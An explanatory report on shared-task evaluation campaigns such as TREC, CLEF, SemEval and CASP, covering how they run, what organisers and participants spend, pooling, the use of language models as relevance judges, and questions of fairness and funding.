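# Shared-task evaluation campaigns: what they cost and what they bring to participants, organisers and the research community

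## How a shared-task campaign works and who is involved

A shared task is an evaluation in which many research teams work on the same problem with the same data, and one group of organisers scores all the results in the same way. Shared tasks are common in research on search engines, natural language processing (NLP) and computer vision, and are also used in some parts of biology. Without a shared task, a team that picks its own test data and measure of success can often find a setting in which its method looks good, and nobody can compare its results with those of a team that picked differently.

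Shared tasks have different names in different fields. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) treats "challenge", "benchmark" and "evaluation campaign" as synonyms for "shared task". A campaign may include several tasks. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, calls them tracks, and CLEF, a European series, groups them into labs.

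### From the call to the workshop

Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, divide a shared task into training, a dry run, evaluation and adjudication. Much of the work comes before and after these phases. At TREC, for instance, a programme committee first chooses tracks from the proposals it receives. In its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), NIST asks proposers what they expect to learn, who will take part, and whether the track will produce a collection that others can reuse. Once a track is accepted, its organisers publish a call for participation with a task description and a calendar, and teams register.

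The organisers next release training data, usually examples with the correct answers, which the teams use to build and tune their systems. Some tasks have a "closed" track, in which teams use only the organisers' data, and an "open" track, in which they may add their own. The organisers mostly rely on each team's own account of what it added. In the dry run, teams check that their output is in the right format and the organisers check that the scoring program works.

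In the blind test, which comes next, the organisers send out test data without the answers, and each team returns its system's output, called a run. A team can often submit several runs, for example with different settings. Hopfgartner, Hanbury and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation-as-a-Service for the Computational Sciences*, call this arrangement data-to-algorithms, because the data travel to the participants. The reverse arrangement, algorithms-to-data, is for data that the organisers cannot hand out. The organisers score the runs, and in the adjudication phase participants can raise problems, such as a wrong entry in the answer key, before the results become final.

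The campaign ends with written reports and a meeting. CLEF's *Submission Instructions* for 2026 require participants to describe their systems in working notes of at least five pages. The organisers must write an overview paper covering the task, the data, the teams and their approaches, and the results. According to NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026, TREC publishes every run under the name of the organisation that submitted it and forbids participants to use their results in advertising.

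In the 2026 cycle of CheckThat!, a CLEF lab on fact-checking, the blind test took up at most a week of more than a year. One of the lab's tasks was to find the scientific paper that a social media post mentions without linking to it (Struß, 2026, *CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). According to CLEF's *CheckThat! Lab* page (2025), the website went up in September 2025 and registration closed on 23 April 2026. The test data came out in May, and runs were due on 7 May. Teams then had three weeks to write their papers, reviewers had until the end of June, and the conference took place in Jena in late September.

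### Scoring one query

In information retrieval, the study of search, a campaign centres on a test collection, which consists of a set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments. TREC uses the word "topic" for the fuller statement behind a query. Each relevance judgment records an assessor's decision on whether a given document answers a given query.

One of the topics at the first TREC was about rail strikes. To count as relevant, a document had to report on a strike that was coming or under way, give its location, and describe the state of the negotiations. Suppose a system returns the following five documents at the top of its list. (The topic is real; the documents are made up.)

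| Rank | Document | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Workers at a Chicago commuter railway vote to strike while contract talks go on | relevant |
| 2 | A history of the American railway strikes of the 1890s | not relevant |
| 3 | Third day of a walkout on a Canadian freight line; mediators meet both sides | relevant |
| 4 | A columnist argues that rail strikes hurt farmers | not relevant |
| 5 | Strike deadline nears at a New Jersey railway as pay talks stall | relevant |

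Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. With a cutoff at five documents, it is 3/5 = 0.6. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents in the collection that the system returned. If the collection holds twelve relevant documents on this topic, recall at the same cutoff is 3/12 = 0.25. The second document shows why the task is harder than matching words, since it probably contains "rail" and "strike" more often than the others.

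Suppose the organisers also score an ordinary keyword search, and two of its top five documents are relevant, so its precision is 0.4. It can serve as the baseline, the existing method against which people compare a new one. If better methods were already available, this baseline is weak, and beating it proves little. A result on one topic also proves little, because a system that does well on one topic can do badly on the next. The standard TREC collections therefore have about 50 topics, and the scorer averages over them. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the submissions by such a score.

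The choice of measure also matters. Precision at five would still be 0.6 if the three relevant documents had ranked third, fourth and fifth instead of first, third and fifth, although a user would notice the difference. Voorhees (2007) reports in *TREC* that NIST's free scoring program computes about 85 numbers for each run. Researchers have settled on a small set of them as the standard.

In most language-processing tasks, annotators finish the answer key before the test begins, and the organisers withhold it until scoring. Data withheld in this way are called a held-out test set. Retrieval campaigns can't easily prepare a full key in advance. Judging every document for every topic at the first TREC would have taken more than 74 million decisions. The assessors instead waited for the participants' runs and read only the documents that some system had ranked near the top, a method called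 pooling. Participants in a retrieval campaign therefore help to produce the answer key used to score them.

### Why TREC began

NIST and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started similar campaigns to evaluate speech processing in 1987, before TREC began. But TREC became the model for many later campaigns, and the reasons for founding it are unusually well documented.

Researchers had been testing retrieval methods on shared collections since the 1960s, when a group at Cranfield in England built one with 1,400 documents and 225 queries. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* names two things that were still missing thirty years later. The first was a concerted effort to compare results. Some groups used the same collections, but they did not use the same measures or compare their results with each other's. Harman quotes Karen Spärck Jones,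 a British pioneer of the field, who complained in 1981 that the striking feature of two decades of tests was their "lack of consolidation".

The second was a collection of realistic size. RTI International, a research institute that NIST later hired to study TREC's economic effects, puts the average collection available in 1991 at about 12,000 documents. The first TREC had 742,611, roughly sixty times as many. According to Voorhees, the operators of commercial search systems did not believe that methods tested on the small collections would work on their own much larger ones. The small collections were also a scientific concern, because some techniques that seemed bound to help, such as searching for phrases as well as single words, had repeatedly failed to improve results on them. Harman thought larger collections might show that these techniques worked.

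TREC began when DARPA asked NIST for a large collection for Tipster, its text-processing programme. NIST proposed adding a workshop, and NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* notes that it was open to groups without DARPA funding. Twenty-five systems took part. Firms that wanted to protect their algorithms could enter for evaluation only.

The first round was a weak test of methods, as Harman openly acknowledged. Most groups had spent their time getting their software to cope with the volume of text, for example by finding enough storage for the indexes, and had little left for experiments. They also had hardly any reliable judgments to train on. Harman asked readers to treat the scores as a preliminary baseline and to draw no firm conclusions about which methods were better. After a year, the field mainly had a large collection, a procedure, and about two dozen groups whose systems could now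 handle data on that scale.

### Campaigns, contests and open benchmarks

Other fields and regions followed. In retrieval, NTCIR began in Japan in 1999 and CLEF in Europe in 2000, both on the TREC model. In language processing, SemEval started in 1998 as Senseval, with tasks on distinguishing word senses, and has run every year since 2012. The Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) has had shared tasks since 1999, and WMT, the main machine translation campaign, offered ten shared tasks in 2016. Computer vision had the PASCAL challenges from 2005 to 2013 and, from 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet challenge, in which programs had to recognise the objects in photographs. In biology, CASP has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994, using proteins whose structure a laboratory has worked out but not yet made public. Kaggle, a commercial website, hosts data analysis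 contests.

It would be a mistake to lump all of these together when asking what they cost, because different people pay.

TREC, CLEF and SemEval are recurring research campaigns, organised mostly by researchers who do the work on top of their jobs. The *Preface* to CLEF's 2025 proceedings describes them as "volunteering their time and effort". TREC is a partial exception, since NIST employs staff and pays for human judging, though it does not promise judging to every track. Each participating team covers its own expenses. The research community expects papers, and usually data that others can reuse.

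In a prize contest, of the kind Kaggle made popular, a company or other sponsor sets a problem it wants solved and offers money for the best entries. The sponsor's costs are fairly predictable. Entrants who win nothing do most of the work, and entrants do not have to write a paper about what they tried unless the rules require it.

A permanently open benchmark is a dataset with a fixed scoring rule, no closing date and often a leaderboard. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests released in 2018, is a well-known example. Its makers paid once to assemble it and then had to keep the scoring server running, while users pay for their own experiments. Nobody has to arrange a workshop or write an overview. However, instead of taking one blind test, teams can submit repeatedly to the same test set.

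Shared-task campaigns overlap with open benchmarks and contest sites. Once the organisers of a campaign publish the test answers, anyone can use the data as an open benchmark. Parra Escartín and colleagues give the example of a set of language-analysis programs whose developers reported results on data from the 2009 CoNLL task. Research campaigns also use the same kind of software as contest sites. A 2026 SemEval task on detecting political and social polarisation in online posts ran on Codabench, a competition platform, and Naseem and colleagues (2026) report more than 10,000 submissions.

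### How many campaigns, and how many teams

There seems to be no count of all shared tasks, but the large series give an idea of the scale. TREC had seven tracks in 2026. CLEF had 14 labs in 2025 (Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum*), and IR Anthology's *Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF)* page lists 392 papers in that year's working notes. *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation* (Ruiz-Dolz, 2026) announces 14 tasks for the current NTCIR round. SemEval's 2025 proceedings contain 332 papers on 11 tasks, and all but 11 of these papers must describe participants' systems.

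Many more shared tasks run outside the big series. Parra Escartín and colleagues counted 67 at just three language-processing conferences in 2020. They also cite an earlier estimate of over 100 for 2014 to 2016 combined. Shared tasks have probably become more common, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, so the rate of growth is uncertain.

The number of teams depends heavily on whether one counts those that register or those that finish. *Overview of ImageCLEF 2025* (Ionescu et al., 2026) reports that 193 teams registered for the lab's image tasks and 56 finished, with 493 runs and 45 papers between them. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (2025), on how online news spreads manipulative narratives, lists 310 registered teams and 66 with official results. The polarisation task had over 1,000 participants at the start and 67 teams at the end. Signing up takes little effort and is often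 just a way to get the data, so the lower figures are a better guide to how many teams did the work. By those figures, a popular task today appears to have two or three times as many teams as the whole of the first TREC.

### Who pays and who gains

The organisers define the task, prepare the data, score the runs and report the results. Annotators and assessors are grouped with the organisers here, as are the agencies and companies that fund them. The participants build systems and submit runs. The third group is researchers who never enter but use the test collections, scoring programs and published papers. They are easy to overlook because they aren't on any list of teams, but the RTI study includes them among TREC's beneficiaries.

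One person can belong to more than one of these groups. Organisers and annotators sometimes enter their own task, even though they have seen the test data or could have seen it. Parra Escartín and colleagues found that some researchers consider this unethical, while others trust the organisers to work under the same conditions as everyone else. The case for allowing it is strongest for languages with few resources, because the people who can prepare the data may be nearly the only ones who would take part.

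## What organisers spend and what they receive

Organising a shared task takes about half a working year of somebody's time, even before anyone pays for the correct answers. Richard, Blum and colleagues, in *Practical issues*, a chapter of a book on AI competitions, list sixteen jobs and estimate the hours for each, mainly from their own experience of running contests. The estimates add up to 960 hours, or 24 forty-hour weeks. Grouped by kind of work, they look like this:

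| Work | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Finding, reviewing and formatting the data | 150 |
| Defining the task, the scoring, the file formats and the rules | 150 |
| Baseline software and a starting kit for participants | 100 |
| Website, instructions for participants, trial run | 100 |
| Running the contest and answering questions | 100 |
| Workshop and proceedings | 150 |
| Analysing the results, writing reports, putting them online | 200 |
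| Handing out prizes | 10 |

Five of the sixteen jobs take 100 hours each: formatting the data, writing the baseline software, running the contest, writing the reports and editing the proceedings. About 500 hours of work come before the contest opens, and most of the rest comes after it closes. Richard and colleagues warn that the figures vary from contest to contest. They also allow only 50 hours for finding and reviewing data, and none for creating it.

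The amount of money organisers spend varies widely. The 2020 edition of L2RPN ("Learning to Run a Power Network"), a contest in which programs operate a simulated electricity grid, lasted four months and had about 300 participants. The organisers spent 170,000 euros on design and scientific expertise, 120,000 on engineering, 70,000 on data, and 30,000 on prizes, travel and a conference. The total was 390,000 euros, or about 1,300 per participant. HADACA, a series of contests on health data, held its 2024 edition as a one-week winter school in the French Alps. It cost 30,000 euros for around fifty people, including accommodation and meals.

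Much of the gap comes from what the organisers counted. The HADACA figure is the price of an event, and L2RPN spent the same amount on its own prizes, travel and conference. Somebody also had to design HADACA's tasks and prepare its data, but presumably did so on a university salary. L2RPN also had to build its problem from scratch. Several people worked for over a year on the simulator and its synthetic data, at a cost of about 200,000 euros. (This is probably the same money as the data and engineering items above, which come to 190,000.)

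At an assumed 50 euros an hour, the 960 hours would cost 48,000 euros, an eighth of the L2RPN budget. So a contest with ready-made data probably costs tens of thousands of euros, much of it in unpaid time, and one that needs a new simulator or new data can cost several hundred thousand. A long series costs far more. RTI estimated TREC's total cost at 29 million dollars.

### Why correct answers cost so much

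Organisers can reuse a website or a scoring program the following year, but once they publish the answers to a blind test, they need new ones for the next round. Producing these answers takes expertise, and the work grows with the size of the test. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) points out that the assessors' pay is only part of the cost, because somebody also has to write clear guidelines, coordinate the work and check that the judgments are consistent.

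The 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and writes an answer from them, had 301 topics. Pooling left about 360 passages to judge per topic, or about 108,000 judgements in all. NIST's assessors judged passages for 89 topics, and they read the full pool for fewer than a third of those 89.

Some campaigns need experts to produce the answers. For VISCERAL, a campaign on three-dimensional medical scans, the organisers hired radiologists to outline organs by hand and had other radiologists check the outlines, according to Hopfgartner and colleagues. In CASP, the protein contest, the answers come from laboratory experiments. The organisers could hardly pay for those experiments themselves, so they call for targets before each round, and the laboratories' funders in effect cover the cost.

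### Letting language models judge

The newest way to save money is to have a language model make the relevance judgments. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of image search, OpenAI's o3 labelled 6,554 pairs of a query and a search result for about six dollars. At that rate, the 108,000 decisions in the RAG track would cost around a hundred dollars. When o3 accepted a result, an expert agreed 83% of the time, but o3 missed about a third of the results that the expert accepted.

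Early tests gave similar results. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's relevance judgments with those of the human assessors of an old TREC collection. The model agreed with the assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged irrelevant but on only 50% of those they had judged relevant.

Organisers mainly want to know whether such errors change the ranking of systems. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this during the 2024 RAG track, on 77 search runs from 19 teams. GPT-4o graded each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer). NIST's assessors used a different method for each of three groups of topics. For the first group, of 27 topics, they judged the full pool without help. For the second, they saw only the passages that the model had not graded 0. For the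 third, they also saw the model's grades and could correct them.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. If d is the share of all pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order, then

tau = 1 − 2d.

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they disagree on half the pairs. The runs were scored with nDCG@20, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the first twenty. On the 27 topics with full human judging, tau was 0.89, so the model and the assessors disagreed on about one pair of runs in eighteen. When tau was calculated for each topic separately, it averaged only 0.55. The model's errors are common, but they largely cancel out over many topics.

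GPT-4o also graded more leniently than the assessors, who confirmed its top grade for 263 passages and lowered it by one step for 384. On a topic about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, GPT-4o gave full marks to a list of clues that describe Marius without naming him, but the assessor rejected the list.

Filtering out the passages the model graded 0 cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. But the rankings from the two mixed procedures were no closer to the fully human ranking than the model's ranking was. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that model judgments can replace human ones for ranking runs, and that mixed procedures cost more without an obvious benefit. The second conclusion is weaker because each procedure covered different topics.

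Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute both the conclusion and how people might use it. Both had worked on the 2023 paper, which also found a high tau (0.86) but still warned against giving up human assessors. They note that tau is pushed up because bad systems are easy to tell from good ones. Among the 20 best systems in the 2024 track, tau was only 0.51, which means that the LLM and human assessments ranked about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers need comparisons among the top systems to show an improvement on the best existing method.

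Clarke and Dietz also argue that participants can run the model judge themselves. A team from Clarke's university entered a run to show this. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary runs, graded them with GPT-4o, and sorted them mainly by the model's preferences and grades. The run came fifth under model judging and 28th under human judging. Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing something similar by re-sorting every submitted run with the track's own model grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under model judging, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judging. Among the top five, the rank correlation (tau) between the model and human orders was −0.40, so the model's order was closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself.

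This matters even if nobody cheats, because many search systems now use language models to rank their results. Clarke and Dietz cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog and colleagues, 2025), which found that model judges clearly favour such systems. According to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the same research found no systematic bias against AI-generated content, so the bias seems to concern the ranking method more than the text itself.

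The first of two decent replies is that systems containing a language model merit some of the higher grades a model judge gives them. When Clarke and Dietz re-sorted the runs by the model's grades, the runs also improved by human judgment, because a model that judges well also ranks well. However, this reply is limited because a model judge can't be used to show that a system is better than the judge itself.

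The other reply is that some of the disagreement about the top systems is noise. Clarke and Dietz concede that 27 topics is a small number. Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the money and time to have a second person judge the same topics, so nobody knows how well two human assessors would have agreed on the best 20 systems.

The track's 2025 round supports this reply to some extent. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used a group of models from several companies instead of one. The assessors only had time to cover 22 of the 105 topics. The published human and model scores put the same runs in first and second place. Among the ten runs with the highest human scores, the model scores reverse the order of 11 of the 45 pairs, again about a quarter. But in ten of those 11 pairs, the human scores differ by 0.013 or less,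 and 22 topics are hardly enough to separate runs that close.

Automatic judgments still agree poorly with the assessors' on single documents. In one task of the same round, teams submitted their own automatic judgments, and the best reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34.

Sometimes organisers use a model because the human judging is not completed as planned. In another 2025 track, systems had to predict which of more than a thousand simulated expert models would best answer a question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors were meant to judge the answers, but that this plan was only partly carried out. NIST instead supplied correct answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every response with them. This is less circular than the RAG procedure, because the model does not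 decide what the right answer is. However, the resulting test was small, since only 16 questions had at least one relevant response.

On this evidence, organisers can use models to rank systems of mixed quality cheaply. They shouldn't rely on models alone to pick the winner, or to build a test collection that others will use for years, because later systems are likely to use the judging model or a similar one. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but participants can use them too. Organisers will therefore still have to pay for some human judgments in each round, if only to check whether the model's ranking can still be trusted.

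### What organisers get back

Most organisers of research campaigns are volunteers, so they benefit in ways other than pay. Because they choose the problem and the data, they get a dataset that fits their own questions. They also get the results of many methods they would never have had time to build. Participants and later users of the data normally cite the overview paper. Hopfgartner and colleagues also expect organisers to gain in reputation, especially when a task becomes the accepted benchmark in its area.

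Organisers can also learn how to define their problem. In *Pursuing a Moving Target*, Eskevich, Jones and colleagues (2016) look back on a video search and linking task they started in 2011 at MediaEval, a campaign for multimedia research. At the start they did not know, for example, whether crowdworkers could write suitable queries and judge the results. They changed the collection, the kind of user and the scoring measures from year to year as they learned more. A research group could have done some of this alone, but without the participants' feedback.

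Companies that supply the data benefit in other ways. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe how a provider of news and advertising recommendations let researchers test their algorithms on its live service. The company picked up ideas from participants, saved development time, and received job applications that mentioned the campaign. It could also gain some influence over what researchers work on. Richard and colleagues add that companies use contests to assess candidates and promote their brand. Campaign organisers wrote both accounts, and neither puts a value on these gains, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

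### When organisers enter their own task

An organiser who also takes part can get a good result for their own method. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 language-processing tasks held between 2014 and 2016 and reports that organisers took part in 5.8% of them. The paper's table suggests that this figure is the share of teams, since 56 of the 966 teams belonged to organisers. If it were the share of tasks, it would mean about six tasks, which could hardly have had 56 such teams when those tasks averaged 3.5 participants. Organisers therefore probably took part in well over 5.8% of the tasks.

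Organisers who took part did very well. Nissim and colleagues put ranks on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last to compare tasks of different sizes. Organisers averaged 0.08, and teams without any company members averaged 0.52. The paper suggests that the small number of participants can explain the difference, since teams without company members were in fields of 12.1 on average. But an average team would score about 0.5 on this scale in a field of any size. Organisers may have known the problem better, faced weaker opponents or benefited from seeing the data early, and the averages don't show which.

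Nissim and colleagues would let organisers enter their own tasks, because they think progress in research matters more than a fair contest. In a task with three or four teams, a ban could remove the strongest system and leave little to compare. They ask organisers to declare their participation in the overview and in the paper on their system, which did not always happen in the tasks they reviewed.

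Letting organisers compete in their own task can be unfair to the other teams, and it can also mislead readers, who use the ranking as evidence about methods. An organiser who has spent months with the test data may unintentionally build a system that suits its quirks, and the ranking will then make the method look better than it is. If the organiser's role is declared, readers know about this risk, but they still can't tell how much to discount the result.

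Pooling gives retrieval campaigns some protection against organisers having an advantage, because nobody can tune a system to answers that don't exist yet. Model judging weakens this protection, since organisers who choose the model and write its instructions can find out in advance how it will grade. There was no sign of such an advantage in the 2025 RAG track, though the evidence is a single run. The organisers' run, which used a Qwen3 model to sort its results, came seventh both under human judging and under a group of judges that included a Qwen3 model.

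A reasonable compromise would be to publish the organisers' results next to the ranking but leave them unranked. The other teams could still compare their systems with a strong one, and the organisers would have less to gain from their head start.

### Who pays in the long run

A campaign needs money and people every year, but research grants end. Participation in the video task run by Eskevich and colleagues grew while several related projects had funding and was affected when the funding ended, although the research was still making progress. In 2015 they moved the task to TRECVid, NIST's video campaign, where they could hand over some of the organising to NIST and reach large laboratories and companies. They still called sustainability the most critical issue, because they needed staff and technical resources beyond the life of any one project.

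CASP had one large public grant, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a project period from June 2012 to 31 May 2025. According to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a copy of the grant record, the University of California at Davis received $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year. If the other year's award was similar, the central organisation of a two-year round would cost nearly $1.3 million, not including the laboratories' experiments. CASP has called for targets for a 2026 round since the project period ended.

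TREC depends mainly on NIST, although some track organisers bring their own money. Upadhyay and colleagues, for example, had support from Canada's research council for science and engineering, Microsoft and the data company Snowflake. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its 2026 funding was in some doubt because the president had asked for steep cuts to research. CSA News' *Research funding holds steady* (2026) reports that congressional appropriators rejected those cuts in the spending package they released in January, which included the Commerce bill. This is reassuring for federal research as a whole, but it doesn't determine how much a single programme like TREC will receive.

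TREC has continued. Its 2025 meeting took place online in December (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)*), and NIST scheduled the next one for November 2026. Human judging looks less secure. Both of the 2025 tracks described above received less of it than their organisers wanted, though a shortage of time may explain this as well as a shortage of money. In its call for 2027 tracks, NIST writes that it tries to support manual assessment for as many tracks as possible but can't predict its resources so far ahead. Anyone proposing a track for 2027 therefore needs a plan for scoring the runs with few or no human judgments.

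## What participants spend and what they gain

A team that enters a shared task has to learn the task, build a system by a fixed date and pay for the computing. It usually also writes a paper, sends somebody to the workshop, and risks a poor rank under its own name. Hardly anyone adds up the time and money involved, but the total can easily exceed what the organisers spend.

### The cost of one entry

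*Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports 249 replies to a survey of teams that had entered contests at MICCAI 2021, a medical imaging conference. The median team spent 80 working hours developing its method, and a quarter spent 200 or more. Training took a median of 267 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), but the final model needed only about 24, so most of the computing went into versions that the team discarded. If an hour of work costs 50 euros and a GPU hour costs two, a typical entry cost about 4,000 euros in labour and 530 in computing.

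About a third of the teams (32%) said they had too little time, and most of these wanted several more weeks. A quarter said their computing equipment held them back.

The median team decided to submit only two and a half weeks before the deadline, and had already put in 60 hours by then. Other teams presumably do similar work and then drop out, but the survey covered only teams that submitted. At ImageCLEF 2025, 137 of the 193 registered teams never finished. If each spent ten hours, their total would be 1,370 hours, more than the half working year it takes to organise a contest. The true figure could be much lower, because many teams register only to get the data.

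### Twelve teams and one group of organisers

Suppose twelve teams finish a task and each spends one person-month, or 160 hours. Development takes 80 of those hours, the figure from the imaging survey, and the other 80 are an allowance for reading the rules, preparing the data, writing the paper and attending the workshop. The teams then spend twelve person-months in total, compared with about six for the organisers.

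This ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If each team needed a total of only 80 hours, the participants together would spend as much time as the organisers. If sixty teams, about the number that finish the most popular tasks, each spent a month, the participants would spend ten times as much time as the organisers.

Some of this work is duplicated. If 40 of each team's 160 hours go into tasks that every team does the same way, such as loading the data and getting the baseline to run, eleven of the twelve teams duplicate a total of 440 hours, or 23% of all participants' time. Organisers can reduce this by supplying baseline software and a starting kit, which Richard and colleagues estimate takes 100 hours of work. With twelve teams, the kit saves as much time as it takes to make if it saves each team a little over eight hours.

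The amount of duplication in the remaining work is harder to estimate. Half of the teams in the imaging survey reimplemented a published method, and 84% of the neural networks used a standard design. Only 9% of respondents had found nothing suitable in the literature and built something mostly new. Nissim and colleagues consider reimplementing existing systems a waste of time, and it usually is for the team that does it. But when several teams build the same method separately, readers can see whether its score depends on the details of one implementation. The first two or three versions are useful for this, but a tenth probably adds very little.

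Some teams would have done the research anyway. In the imaging survey, 65% of respondents said they entered to compare their own method with others, and many of them probably had a method already. If teams would have spent half of the 120 non-routine hours on the same research without the campaign, the campaign adds 100 hours of work per team instead of 160, or 7.5 person-months across the twelve teams instead of 12. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work teams would have done anyway.

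The campaign also saves these teams the work of finding data, designing a test and running baselines themselves. If it saves each of the twelve teams 80 hours, the total is 960 hours, the same number the organisers worked. A team that would not otherwise have worked on the problem saves nothing, so its whole month is extra work, and whether that was worthwhile depends on what the team would have done instead.

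### Effort in prize contests

Economists have a standard model of how hard people compete for a prize, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. It treats a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. Suppose that n equally able entrants compete for a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and each of the others spends y, that entrant's expected profit is

V · x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x.

Each entrant keeps adding effort until one more euro of it brings in only one more euro of expected prize. Because the entrants are all alike, they all stop at the same amount:

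x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together, n entrants competing for a prize worth V put in effort worth V(n − 1)/n. With two entrants, that is half the value of the prize, and with twelve it is eleven twelfths. Each additional entrant lowers the others' chances, so they try less hard, but the total effort rises towards the value of the prize. If only the winning entry is useful, most of this effort is wasted.

At 50 euros an hour, the twelve teams in the example spend 96,000 euros' worth of time. According to the model, they would enter for the money alone only if the prize were about 105,000 euros. Most research campaigns offer nothing close to that, so entrants must want something else.

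Eisenmann and colleagues asked their respondents why they took part. The most common reason was to exchange knowledge (70%). Other reasons included getting access to the data (52%), having a part in the joint publication (50%) and winning (42%). Only 16% cited awards or prize money, though some of the contests offered none.

Teams get the data and the feedback wherever they rank. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore applies only to rewards that depend on beating other teams, such as prizes and prestige. The more participants value rewards such as data and feedback, the less effort shared tasks waste compared with prize contests.

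### What participants complain about

Parra Escartín and colleagues ran the broadest survey of opinion on shared tasks in language processing. They kept an anonymous 30-question survey online from April to June 2017, advertised it on mailing lists and social media, and published the results in 2021. They received 175 responses and analysed 167, excluding eight from people who did not know what a shared task was.

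The survey's respondents were self-selected, and the response rate cannot be calculated. The sample may therefore be unrepresentative, although Parra Escartín and colleagues consider it large enough because it meets a textbook minimum of 30 for survey research. Most opinion questions used a four-point scale with labels only at the ends and no "not sure" option, and the comments show that some people were guessing. Of the respondents who had taken part in shared tasks, 80% had done so at least twice, so people who found participation too burdensome and stayed away are probably underrepresented.

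Only five respondents had pulled out of a task. Their reasons were a high barrier to entry, poor documentation, hard-to-get data, earlier results they couldn't reproduce, unexpected extra work, a system that wasn't ready in time, and other commitments. None mentioned fear of a low rank, which Parra Escartín and colleagues suspect is a common reason. Five people are too few to test that suspicion, and some may not have wanted to admit to such a fear.

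Respondents with bad experiences also said that some organisers released the data late, changed the annotation while teams were training their systems, or switched to a different evaluation measure halfway through. Changing the annotation or the measure may take the organisers an afternoon, but every team then has to redo part of its work.

Most respondents (81%) agreed that well-resourced groups, in terms of both staff and computing power, have an unfair advantage, and almost half of these agreed strongly. Two of the people who disagreed wrote that the advantage was real but that shared tasks shouldn't be seen as competitions.

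Of the respondents, 66% tended to tune their systems to the task's scoring measure instead of to a real application, and 40% said they always did. Several defended this by saying they had entered to do well. Similarly, 71% of the teams in the imaging survey took the contest's measure into account when choosing their settings. Such tuning is sensible for a single team but may be of little use once the task is over.

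Respondents were divided on whether success in a shared task matters for future funding. Only 29% chose either end of the scale, in equal numbers, and comments from those in the middle suggest that a good result helps a little but isn't crucial. If so, a bad rank also carries little financial risk for most academic teams.

### Companies and university teams

Nissim and colleagues provide some evidence on the advantage of well-resourced groups. Their sample of about 100 tasks included 732 teams with no company members, 93 with only company members and 85 mixed teams. They calculated each team's place on their scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last) as a normalised rank:

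normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1).

A team that comes third out of eleven gets (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.2.

Company-only teams and mixed teams had similar average relative ranks, at 0.23 and 0.22 (lower is better), while teams without a company averaged 0.52. In a field of twelve, this is the difference between finishing third or fourth and finishing about seventh.

Resources probably explain part of this gap. Nissim and colleagues cite a team that came top at the 2013 machine translation campaign by using a computer with a terabyte of memory, which improved the team's score by about 0.8%. The other teams probably had no comparable machine. Companies may also enter tasks close to their own products, or send experienced engineers where universities send students. They may also withdraw when they expect to do badly, which would improve their average, but Nissim and colleagues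 had no way to count withdrawals.

They put progress in research ahead of fairness because they think some inequality is unavoidable and rules that try to remove it can slow the field down. Their main example is the closed track, which allows only the organisers' training data. By 2017 most of the best systems relied on models already trained on other text. Banning these models would have kept out the best methods, but allowing them meant that teams no longer competed on equal terms.

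They propose a "public track" as the main competition. Teams could use any resources they liked, provided they then made them freely available. A company might still win one year because of its data, but its rivals would have that data the next year. Teams that can't share their resources would compete in a separate proprietary track.

Public rankings raise concerns about fairness. Parra Escartín and colleagues drew attention to ethical problems that arise from competition in 2017. A ranking can affect a group's reputation, and a small laboratory that expects to lose to a large company may not enter at all, in which case the field would lose whatever that laboratory might have tried.

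Unequal resources also make a shared task a poor experiment. If one system had ten times as much training data as another, its higher score is weak evidence that its method is better. Nissim and colleagues accept this and offer the public track partly as a solution. The track should work fairly well for data and software, but a team can't hand over its staff or computers when the task ends. A respondent to the 2017 survey complained that very large datasets put teams without enough computing power at a disadvantage. Organisers can address the gap in computing power more directly by limiting the hardware or asking every team to report how much computing it used.

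### What teams get in return

Many newcomers use shared tasks to get started in a field quickly. In the imaging survey, 54% of respondents had never entered a machine-learning contest, and 53% were doctoral or master's students. Organisers supply a defined problem, data, a deadline and often a working baseline. Several respondents to the 2017 survey described the steep learning curve as a benefit because it made them understand a new area quickly.

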